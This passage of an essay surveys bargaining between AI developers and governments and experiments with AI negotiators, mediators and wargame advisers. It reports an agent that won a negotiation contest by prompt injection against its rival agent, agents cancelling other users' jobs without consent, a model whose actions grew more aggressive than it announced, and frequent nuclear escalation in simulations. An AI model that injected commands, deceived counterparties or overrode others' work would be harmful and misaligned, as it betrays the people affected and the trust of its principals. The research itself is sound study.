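The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced one substantive statement. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese version is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

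The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on Centrum.cz, points out that Bessent's words could describe a commander who approves a whole operation and leaves the software to choose every target, or one who must confirm each strike. The article also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge was narrower but easier to interpret, because launching a nuclear weapon is a single recognisable decision.

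Human involvement might not prevent an accident like Critch's "Flash War" if officers just follow the software's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. A more useful rule might set a minimum time for a decision, or require evidence from a source other than the AI system. Each side would then give up some speed, which is much of military AI's appeal.

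*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. It is also unclear what would happen if either side broke it, since the only penalties in view belong to the trade dispute. On 16 November, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China called this a violation of the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as China being patient while keeping retaliation in reserve.

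So each country can hurt the other, which repeated cooperation requires. But both are using that power to protect a truce over tariffs and chips, and neither has tied it to conduct with AI. The link to trade could even hurt cooperation on AI, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and a quarrel over chips could interrupt the one forum in which the two governments discuss AI accidents. As for the other requirements of a solution, the governments have found a few terms that both like, mainly because the terms require little of either side, but they cannot verify compliance with any of them.

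### Rival companies and the law against collusion

American companies have courts to enforce their contracts, but those courts are an obstacle to the bargain that matters most.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to delay stronger models looks a lot like such an agreement. Critch's boards would have a better case, since a rule about how often they meet their AI system does not directly limit sales. But the rule is meant to stop companies from gaining business by moving faster, and a court could see that as a restraint on competition too.

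The companies might not be able to defend a slowdown in court by arguing that it makes everyone safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers used a similar argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on members competing on price, claiming that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If a slowdown cost subscribers $20 million in delayed products and prevented an expected $1 billion in accidents, a court that followed this reasoning would count the $20 million and might refuse to consider the $1 billion.

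The lawsuit of 18 September 2026 raises the preliminary question of whether there was any agreement. Chatbot subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to one. Under existing law, similar statements by rivals do not by themselves establish an agreement. Still, executives have reason to be careful about publicly offering to slow down if others will. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case accusing the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. The Commission did not have to show that the competitor had accepted.

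Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman's reply is convincing for much of what companies might do together. They can usually share test methods and warn each other about attacks, and a 1984 law reduces the legal risk for research ventures that notify the government. His reply is much less convincing for a joint slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which safety talks officials won't prosecute, but private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers,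 could still sue.

Antitrust exemptions call for caution because the companies that would sign a safety agreement would also profit from less competition, and they could set standards that only large firms can afford to meet. A narrow waiver would have to let the companies discuss the timing of a dangerous training run but not prices or customers, and someone would have to attend the meetings to check that they complied.

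An antitrust waiver that only permitted talks would also leave the prisoner's dilemma in place. Courts do not enforce contracts that antitrust law forbids, so a firm can break a secret agreement to slow down without paying damages. The firms need either permission to sign an enforceable contract, with inspectors and penalties, or a law that binds them all. They can already lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly seek legislation, even if it restrains trade.

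### What two rivals could agree on

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed how far two competitors can cooperate without a waiver. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and both moved up their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027.

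This was an easier bargain than a slowdown. Either company could have gained some prestige by publishing first, but publication would also have endangered its own systems and customers, so neither had much to gain by breaking the agreement. The agreement also did not limit the models that either could train or sell. Outsiders could check the claim without revealing the secret to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

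This is weak evidence about whether companies would coordinate a slowdown. The two companies had already found the danger they coordinated over, and they had a government to report it to. In a slowdown, companies would have to give up revenue because of a danger that is still disputed. The two companies' restraint also doesn't bind a third laboratory that finds the same weaknesses.

### Companies and the American government

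If companies may not negotiate a slowdown with one another, the government can make the same request of all of them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

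The auditors will thus start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. This may not be a serious flaw, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. Whether the Accord matters will depend on the standards. If they only require a company to follow its own procedures, an auditor could approve a company whose procedures are weak.

The Accord does help with the competitive problem, because all six companies take on the same duties at the same time and none loses ground to the others by paying for a safety team. But the commitment is voluntary, so a company can leave once it becomes expensive, and other developers, including the Chinese ones, have not joined. The White House could withhold contracts from a company that left or threaten to regulate it. However, White House encouragement would not protect companies from antitrust suits if they agreed to a wider slowdown.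 In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known of it and approved it.

### Inspectors who stay

Some companies had already given outside evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

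A resident assessor can see things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as how staff responded to a warning during training. But unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't remove because the law put them there, METR's staff stay because Anthropic wants them to. If they found something that would delay an important release, the company could narrow their access at the next renewal. Doing so would damage its reputation, and perhaps its standing under the Accord, so the arrangement constrains Anthropic somewhat, though it is hard to guess how much before the first serious disagreement.

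METR now works inside two rival companies, which could make it more useful than a separate assessor for each. It could in principle confirm to each company that the other was keeping a given safeguard, without revealing technical secrets. A party with hidden strength would need a similar trusted inspector, though here the inspector would verify compliance. Antitrust law would limit this role, because courts can treat competitors who coordinate through a shared partner as if they had coordinated directly. An assessor could probably report on published safety standards safely, but could not safely pass release dates between the companies.

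### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments need constraining too, but companies have had less success with this. Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

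The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic may have been a bargaining failure rather than a conflict between incompatible aims. Anthropic's demand on autonomous weapons was close in substance to official policy, and two months after the ruling, Trump agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in major military decisions. A contract that restated American policy on human control might have satisfied both sides on this issue. If so, the Pentagon gave up a capable model and Anthropic a large customer for an outcome that both liked less.

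The dispute was at least as much about who would have the final say, which is hard to divide. The Pentagon may have feared that a supplier with a veto over one use would later demand a veto over others. Anthropic could promise not to interfere with a model during an operation, but it would keep the technical ability to do so, and the appeals court accepted the government's argument that this ability was a security risk. The Pentagon could promise not to misuse Claude, but Anthropic would have little chance of learning about a violation on a classified network. Neither side had a way to make its promise credible, so the case looks more like Fearon's commitment problem than a misunderstanding. The government may also have valued its freedom to act above anything Anthropic could offer, in which case there was no bargaining range.

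The designation also made failure to agree much worse for Anthropic than losing a contract. Suppose a contract would create a gain worth 20 in money, and no contract leaves both sides with zero. An equal split gives each side 10. Then suppose the government threatens a designation that would cost the company 30 and the government 6. An equal split of the gains measured from this new disagreement point gives the government 22 and the company −2. The company would be better off accepting than being designated, but worse off than if it had never dealt with the government. Anthropic still refused, but other companies watching the case may conclude that they should not ask for limits, and a government that can punish so heavily will hear fewer objections from its suppliers.

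Anthropic could at least take the government to court, where it won once, but the United States and China have nowhere comparable to take their complaints about each other.

### Four designs compared

The existing arrangements are small, but researchers and officials have proposed or tried several bigger ones. The bigger ones address different failures, so the case for one seldom weakens the case for another.

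| Design | Failure it addresses | What it needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | An accident that looks like an attack | A shared threshold for alerts | Does not reduce the incentive to race |
| National regulators that inspect each other | Secret cheating | A regulator with legal powers in each country | Exposes secrets, and nobody can settle a dispute |
| International agency | Disputed findings, and countries outside a two-sided deal | A treaty, staff and money | Great powers can block punishment |
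| Jointly built AI | Clashes between rival AI systems | Agreement on its goals and who controls it | Concentrates power in one system |

A hotline is cheap and quick to set up, but it works only if both sides answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular use in quiet times may help, which is why Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. But even a reliable hotline would not help if the two governments understood each other well and were racing on purpose.

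Argentina and Brazil set a good precedent for mutual inspection. Both had run secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency under which Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilians visit Argentine ones. For AI, each country would first need a national regulator with the right to enter its own laboratories, and the American system still relies mostly on voluntary commitments. Abiri suggests that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a sensible start, because similar rules in both countries would give inspectors something to check. Unless the methods for proving compliance without revealing secrets work well, inspectors would see inside American laboratories, which Trump has so far refused to allow. There would also be no one to break the tie if the inspectors disagreed. Argentina and Brazil dealt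 with this partly by also admitting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

An agency of that kind for AI could judge disputed findings and bring in countries that a deal between two countries would leave out, such as those that host rented data centres. The nuclear agency reports violations to the United Nations Security Council. An AI agency that relied on the Council could not punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each has a veto. It could still publish its findings about one country in time for the other to respond. An agency would also be slow to build. Negotiators worked on the chemical-weapons treaty from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect in 1997.

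Politics slows it further. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China, in its account of the November agenda, wanted more countries involved. So the two governments disagree about the forum as well as the terms, and each prefers the forum where it expects more support.

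The most ambitious design is a single AI system that the rivals build together. Torges describes forms that range from a shared engineering project to a full merger. If every rival joined, there would be no bargaining between rival systems and no competitor's secret programme to inspect. But the partners would have to agree on how to divide all the gains in one negotiation before they began. They would also create a system that nobody outside the project could check or resist, and a mistake in its design would affect all of them at once. A merger between companies would need antitrust approval, and one between the United States and China would require far more sharing than Trump has already refused.

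Torges also considers a less demanding version, in which developers keep separate systems but make them compatible. They might agree on the rewards and environments they use to train the systems to bargain, or all adopt a bargaining component from the same supplier. He thinks developers may have at least weak reasons to prefer this to a joint system. Compatibility is easier when one developer is clearly ahead, because the leader can choose a standard first and the follower then does best by adopting it. In a close race, both may choose before seeing the other's choice. If the American lead is as Trump describes it, the United States can set such a standard now without losing much of that lead, but it may not be able to for long.

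## Using AI systems as negotiators, mediators and advisers

A shared bargaining component like the one Torges suggests is worth adopting only if AI systems bargain well. Some companies already use them to negotiate. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

An AI system can bargain for one principal, mediate between principals, or advise the people who make the decisions. A negotiator's main strength is the number of deals it can consider. If two firms are negotiating a specification with 20 clauses and two possible versions of each clause, they have more than a million packages to choose from, and software could compare them all before every offer. A mediator could hear each side's limits in confidence and propose a deal within both. An adviser could forecast how the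 other side will respond to each option. But a negotiator can commit its principal to a bad contract within seconds, a mediator can favour one side without anybody noticing, and an adviser can change its answer and sound as sure as it did before.

### Bargaining for one side

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. The agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations, later expanded to 182,812. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from each deal, but the two sides' combined gain was smaller.

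The agent that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its position, which is called *prompt injection*. In a serious dispute, this could do a party serious harm. In the example of a prize worth 100, B could take the whole saving of 20 if A's agent revealed that A would settle for 50. The overall winner of the competition planned at length before each negotiation and had safeguards against such tricks. It ranked in the top 1 percent for the value it created with its partners and the top 7 percent for the value it claimed.

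Stronger models also create more value. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer with private information about demand and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible gain and the weakest 91.0 percent. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, which the strongest never did. But all the models took longer than necessary, averaging about three rounds when perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25, and the strongest models took the longest.

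Stronger models did not reliably get a larger share of the gain from a deal. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40 percent of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. A principal therefore can't choose a negotiator from a general ranking of ability and has to test the model in the role it will play.

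The split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be. A principal can exploit this by instructing its agent to be more patient than the principal is, but its rival can do the same. The experiment's prompts also presented each side's patience as fact, whereas a real rival would have reason to doubt it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each and no human approval of individual deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.

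These price differences only move money from one person to another. If both buyer and seller switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by about 23 cents. Each side would still need the stronger model to avoid falling behind, much as the companies in the Production Web have to automate because their competitors do. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which could be a real gain, although people with Haiku may otherwise have made some of those deals.

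People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. A government would find such a disadvantage even harder to notice, because it negotiates a given treaty once and never sees what a better negotiator would have achieved. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not gain significantly from it. Vaccaro's contestants had far more time to refine and test their instructions, which may explain why instructions mattered more in the competition.

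Knowing what the other side wants can even leave an AI negotiator worse off. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, it identified them correctly in its reasoning but conceded them without asking for enough in return. The buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had such a list. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on either side's priorities. Models with this weakness would be poor at trading one clause of a specification for another, the task where software's ability to compare a million packages should help most.

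These experiments all test how agents reach a deal and divide the gains. None gives an agent a chance to break the deal later, so they provide no evidence about whether AI negotiators would write agreements that last.

### When every principal has its own agent

Agents that bargain well for their own principals can still produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* measured this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one set of scenarios, agents representing 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent with messaging and 7 percent without it.

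GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value. A laboratory manager might accept the interference for that reason, but a firm would not let a competitor's agent cancel its work to raise the total.

Messages often failed to help because agents acted before reading them. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user's special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When software blocked the order until the agent had read every message, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without the block. Rivals could adopt this remedy without accepting a common leader. In a simulated clinic,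 better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent, so separate agents don't have to do worse.

Agents that reason alike can also coordinate poorly because they tend to make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents sharing a resource that could complete eight jobs. Groups made up of one model, Sol, completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers give identical agents a way to make different choices. This should work best when agents don't care which role they get, so it may help less between rivals, who usually do care.

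The users in these experiments had different wishes but could easily have compromised. Agents would probably override one another more often if their principals had more at stake, but those principals would also have more reason to fix simple faults such as unread messages.

### Mediating between sides

Most research on AI mediation has involved citizens discussing public questions. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Participants write their opinions, then one language model drafts possible group statements and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The participants criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that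 the statements took account of minority views.

This tests whether people can agree on wording, which is much easier than agreeing on who gives up what. It may also encourage a common fault in diplomacy, because a system that searches for the wording most people will endorse can produce a sentence that each side interprets differently. The American and Chinese understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions already has this weakness. Critics of the Habermas Machine make the related objection that discussion shouldn't be steered towards consensus at all.

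*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests a more useful task for a mediator, which is to list exactly what a group agrees and disagrees about. The list could then serve as the agenda for a vote or a structured negotiation. In talks on the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, it might show that both accept the same definition of a serious loss of control but want different deadlines for reporting one. The negotiators could then concentrate on the deadlines.

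Another limit is people's time, since participants have to read drafts and return with comments. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This makes mediation faster but brings back the problems of delegation, because each person depends on an agent to represent them correctly. The original system also does not correct participants' mistakes. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does not inform them.

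Rival firms and states have much more to gain by lying to a mediator than citizens in a discussion do, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to an AI mediator as much as to a human one. A sealed computing environment could keep each side's stated limits secret, but it would not ensure that they were true. Researchers could learn more by giving two teams private limits and real money, letting them bargain through the mediator, and measuring how many worthwhile deals fail and how much a team gains by exaggerating.

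### Advising people who decide

Letting people make the final decision guards against a bad AI negotiator, but it can also reduce the gains from a good one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, an AI system suggested offers, commented on the players' own offers, or traded for any player who let it. Players liked the suggestions best (44 percent) and delegation much less (19 percent), but only the groups that could delegate gained significantly more than groups without AI. The AI system's offers created more value than the players' own, but players often changed or ignored its suggestions.

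The system knew the chips' exact values. But a minister who rejects a treaty clause suggested by an AI adviser may know something the adviser doesn't, such as how parliament will vote. Keeping humans in control is also worth losing some value when a mistake could be catastrophic, and experiments with simulated crises support keeping that control.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender,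 even when losing. However, every game had a winner, so the models had less reason to settle than leaders in a real crisis would.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two wars resulted from simulated accidents, in which the simulation replaced GPT-5.2's chosen action with a more aggressive one. These two cases still reflect badly on GPT-5.2, because it had already escalated so far that a single accident was enough to start a full-scale nuclear war.

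Deadlines changed the models' behaviour drastically. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it won 75 percent of games with one by escalating sharply as time ran out. A government that had tested it only without deadlines would have learned little about how it behaves in a crisis. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but once the conflict reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Trust built through a series of small agreements may therefore be misplaced when the stakes rise.

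Nobody appears to have replicated Payne's games exactly, but two later tests also included GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. The instructions described a game, demanded a win and didn't mention casualties. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of the test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, and each model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent of its games. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions, but they differ far too much for any one of them to show how GPT-5.2 would advise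 a real government.

A model's advice can also change when a question is worded differently or simply asked again. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a needless strike in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases involving escalation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five of the older models they tested escalated, often unpredictably, as Stanford HAI reports.

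Jensen and colleagues also asked about arms control, which is closer to the bargaining problem. Google's Gemini declined to cooperate in 69 percent of its answers and the Chinese model GLM in 72 percent. But the models could only answer yes or no, so they couldn't make the counteroffers that make up most of a negotiation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

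Keeping the peace is a separate skill from establishing it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
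| Two agents that know the last round | 100% |

The figure for three agents would be somewhat higher even if none of them became more aggressive, because one attack is enough to start a war. It is more surprising that messages reduced the risk of war, since they were not binding, and in Fearon's model free announcements of this kind do not change that risk. But a larger share of the remaining wars began with one side attacking alone. So an agent willing to trust promises can help to keep the peace, but it is also easier to betray. Most of the wars without messages began in the first round, before the agents had any peace to maintain. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

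### A checklist for delegation

The percentages in these experiments will change with each generation of models. The kinds of mistake are more useful to a principal, which can check its own system for them before giving it authority to make commitments.

Before delegating, a principal should test the following:

- **The actual role.** Run the system as buyer or seller, leader or follower, against models from several companies. If it breaks no rule in 300 varied trials, its failure rate under similar conditions is probably below 1 percent, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A clever rival will look for conditions that the trials missed.
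- **Irrelevant changes.** Repeat each case, then change the language, the wording and the order of the options. Have several people write the instructions too. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues that *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* describes, deals between agents varied more than deals between people, because the instructions carried over their authors' differences.
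- **Pressure.** Add a deadline, a losing position, false claims and hidden commands. Include cases with no bargaining range, where the right result is no deal.
- **Broken promises.** Let the other side cheat after signing, and check whether the system notices and responds in proportion. Give it profitable chances to cheat as well.

The tests in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) suggest how to set limits. Each agent has terms that it may accept at once, a minimum that it must never go below, and documents that it needs permission to share. It can also stop and ask its principal. Written instructions alone are not enough, however. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its user wanted to spend $500. A principal should therefore:

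- use separate software to calculate the value of every deal and block any that falls below the minimum;
- withhold secrets that the system doesn't need, and give it a stricter limit than the true one, so that a leak does less damage;
- require human approval for threats, for commitments that are hard to reverse, and for any promise to punish automatically;
- block every commitment until the system has read all pending messages, and agree with the other side on enough time for people to review the terms.

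Satisfaction with the result is a poor guide, as the people with weaker agents in *Project Deal* showed. Better warning signs are in the record of the negotiation:

- The system reveals its limit when asked. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers' agents often overpaid after disclosing their budgets early.
- The final terms stay close to the other side's opening offer, whatever that offer was.
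- It makes concessions on important points and gets little in return, or holds out so long that the delay costs more than it could gain.
- It makes claims that nothing in its files supports, or its actions stop matching its announcements as the stakes rise.

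## Judging whether AI systems can handle the philosophical part

An experimenter can easily tell when a negotiating system has leaked a secret or panicked under a deadline. Other choices in a negotiation have no agreed test. If two AI systems disagree about whether to bind their principals early, or whether a trade restriction is a threat, nobody can look up which of them is right. Wei Dai's 2023 reply to Critch was about problems of this sort. The argument has four steps:

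1. If firms and states have safe AI systems, they could ask those systems to solve the bargaining problem for them.
2. That won't work if the systems are bad at this kind of problem.
3. Bargaining and cooperation are partly philosophical problems.
4. Developers therefore need to make AI systems *philosophically competent*, meaning good at reasoning about questions that have no agreed method for checking an answer. Otherwise somebody has to buy time, and Dai would welcome limits on computing power for that purpose if they are feasible.

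Dai would rather work on *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, so that people or AI systems can deal with new philosophical questions as they come up. Dai prefers this to answering the questions one by one in advance because there will be too many, both while advanced AI arrives and afterwards, and nobody can foresee them all. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes coming to the subject through science, probability theory and decision theory, each of which raised puzzles that seemed to need something more basic. Dai also complains that almost nobody else works on it.

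The value of a delay also depends on how many problems people must solve. To adapt an example of Dai's, suppose people have an even chance of solving any one problem in time, and each ten-year delay halves the chance of failure. Their chance of solving a single problem rises from 50 percent to 75 percent after ten years and 88 percent after twenty, so the first decade helps most. If they must solve four such problems, and the chances are independent, their chance of solving all four rises from 6 percent to 32 percent after ten years and 59 percent after twenty, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. When there are several problems, a good general method would also be valuable, because it would raise the chance of solving each one.

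### Which parts of bargaining are philosophical

Most of bargaining isn't philosophical in Dai's sense. A negotiator can calculate a bargaining range, estimate the chance that inspectors will detect cheating, or prove that two programs will cooperate, and someone else can check the work. Better philosophy would probably not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, where neither side could make its promises credible.

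It is much less clear how anyone would check an answer about when to commit. In DiGiovanni's model, Alice can gain by refusing to learn what Bob has demanded. She might justify this by saying that a wise agent acts as it would have chosen to before it learned anything. But decision theorists haven't agreed how far back she should go. That could be before this negotiation, or before she knew that Bob existed. If she goes back to a point where she didn't know which side she would be on, she may end up offering Bob a much better deal.

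Reasoning about someone who is reasoning about you is hard in a similar way. In the example by DiGiovanni and colleagues, each of the two scheduling assistants expected the other to yield to a stubborn program. Each prediction would have been sensible if the other assistant had not made the same one. Predicting one step further doesn't help, because the other side can do the same.

Two further questions are closer to ethics. The first is whether refusing to export chips is a threat. That depends on what the exporter was entitled to do anyway, which can't be learned from more trade statistics. The second is whose interests count. An agreement that suits two companies but harms their customers is not a Pareto improvement if the customers count. Counting people in other countries, future generations, or the AI systems themselves could also disqualify an agreement.

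So the third step of Dai's argument holds only for a fairly small part of bargaining. That part matters because the answers to its philosophical questions determine what a negotiator calculates, so a system could do all its arithmetic correctly and still lock its principal into a disastrous demand.

### Opposite advice from the same facts

The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between near copies, which could arise if two rival firms used the same AI model to negotiate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, uses a simple version in which each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

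One careful reasoner starts from the chance $q$ that the other copy will cooperate. Cooperating earns $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average and defecting earns $2q$, so defecting is one point better whatever $q$ is. The copies choose separately, so neither can change what the other does. This reasoner therefore defects, following *causal decision theory*, which judges an act only by what it causes.

Another reasoner starts from the chance $r$ that the two copies will make the same choice. Cooperating then earns $2r - 1$ on average and defecting earns $2(1-r)$, so cooperating is better when

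$$2r - 1 > 2(1-r), \quad \text{that is, when } r > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Near copies will probably agree more often than that, so this reasoner cooperates. This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by the outcome one should expect after learning that one has chosen it.

The two reasoners agree about every fact of the case, and both do the arithmetic correctly. A pair of evidential reasoners gets 1 point each, while a pair of causal reasoners gets nothing. A causal reasoner can still object that each cooperator was merely lucky in its partner and would have done even better by defecting, given what the other did.

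Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a small sum. An accurate predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick thought two ways of reasoning about this seemed valid. People who take only the closed box ("one-boxers") expect to find it full. People who take both ("two-boxers") argue that the money is already there or it isn't, so leaving the small sum behind gains nothing.

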